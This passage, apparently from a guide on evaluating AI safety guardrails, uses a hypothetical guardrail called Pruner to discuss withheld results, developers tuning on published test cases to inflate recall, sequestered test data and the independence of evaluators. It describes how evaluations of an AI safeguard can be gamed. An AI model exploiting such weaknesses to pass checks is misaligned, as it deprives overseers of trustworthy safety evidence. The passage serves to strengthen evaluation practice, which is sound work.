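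Confidentiality also makes it easier to hide a bad result. The public report should therefore list what was withheld, the reason, and who has read the withheld material. The report may need to describe a category of harm vaguely, but it can usually give the exact number of failures. For example, Pruner's developer could report that the guardrail missed 15 harmful commands without printing any of them.

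Another problem with publishing test cases is that developers can train their systems on them, deliberately or not. Suppose Pruner's developers had tuned the guardrail on 100 of the 400 unsafe examples and it caught all 100. Its recall on the other 300 would be 260 out of 300, or 87%, instead of the reported 90%. Tuning on more of the dataset would make the difference larger. A future guardrail could score nearly 100% without improving on new cases.

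Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing a few sample cases, keeping the rest private and replacing them regularly. In July 2026, NIST started a testing programme that uses sequestered data, which is kept from the developers, according to ExecutiveGov. But outsiders can't check private cases for wrong labels or unfair tasks, so an independent group could review them and publish the share of cases it disagreed with.

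### Who ran the tests

Pruner's developer chose the tasks, ran the live test and wrote the grading checks. This gave it many opportunities to favour its product, even by accident, though it doesn't make the results false. For example, staff who know which commands the guardrail handles well may write tasks that use those commands.

Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this. The developer still provides access to the model, decides which safeguards to turn off and may hold the only complete logs. It also decides whether to hire the evaluator again. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent outside auditors and evaluators, but their recommendation is also voluntary.

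A report can help readers judge how independent the evaluators were by answering a few questions:

- Who paid for the work, and did payment depend on the result?
- Who chose the tasks, the grader and the rules for excluding runs?
- Did the evaluators receive logs directly from the sandbox or from the developer?
- Could the developer delay, edit or prevent publication?
- Did the evaluators confirm that the version they tested is the one customers receive?

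Complete independence can also make a test worse. An evaluator working without the developer's help might misconfigure the harness, enable the guardrail incorrectly or overlook a hazard that the developer knows well. The developer can explain the system and suggest hazards, while the evaluator keeps control of the final tasks and grading.

If a full outside evaluation would cost too much, an independent group could repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. For Pruner, it could choose 30 of the 120 tasks, run them on the version that customers receive, and compare the outcomes with the developer's logs. The developer should learn which 30 only after the group has finished.
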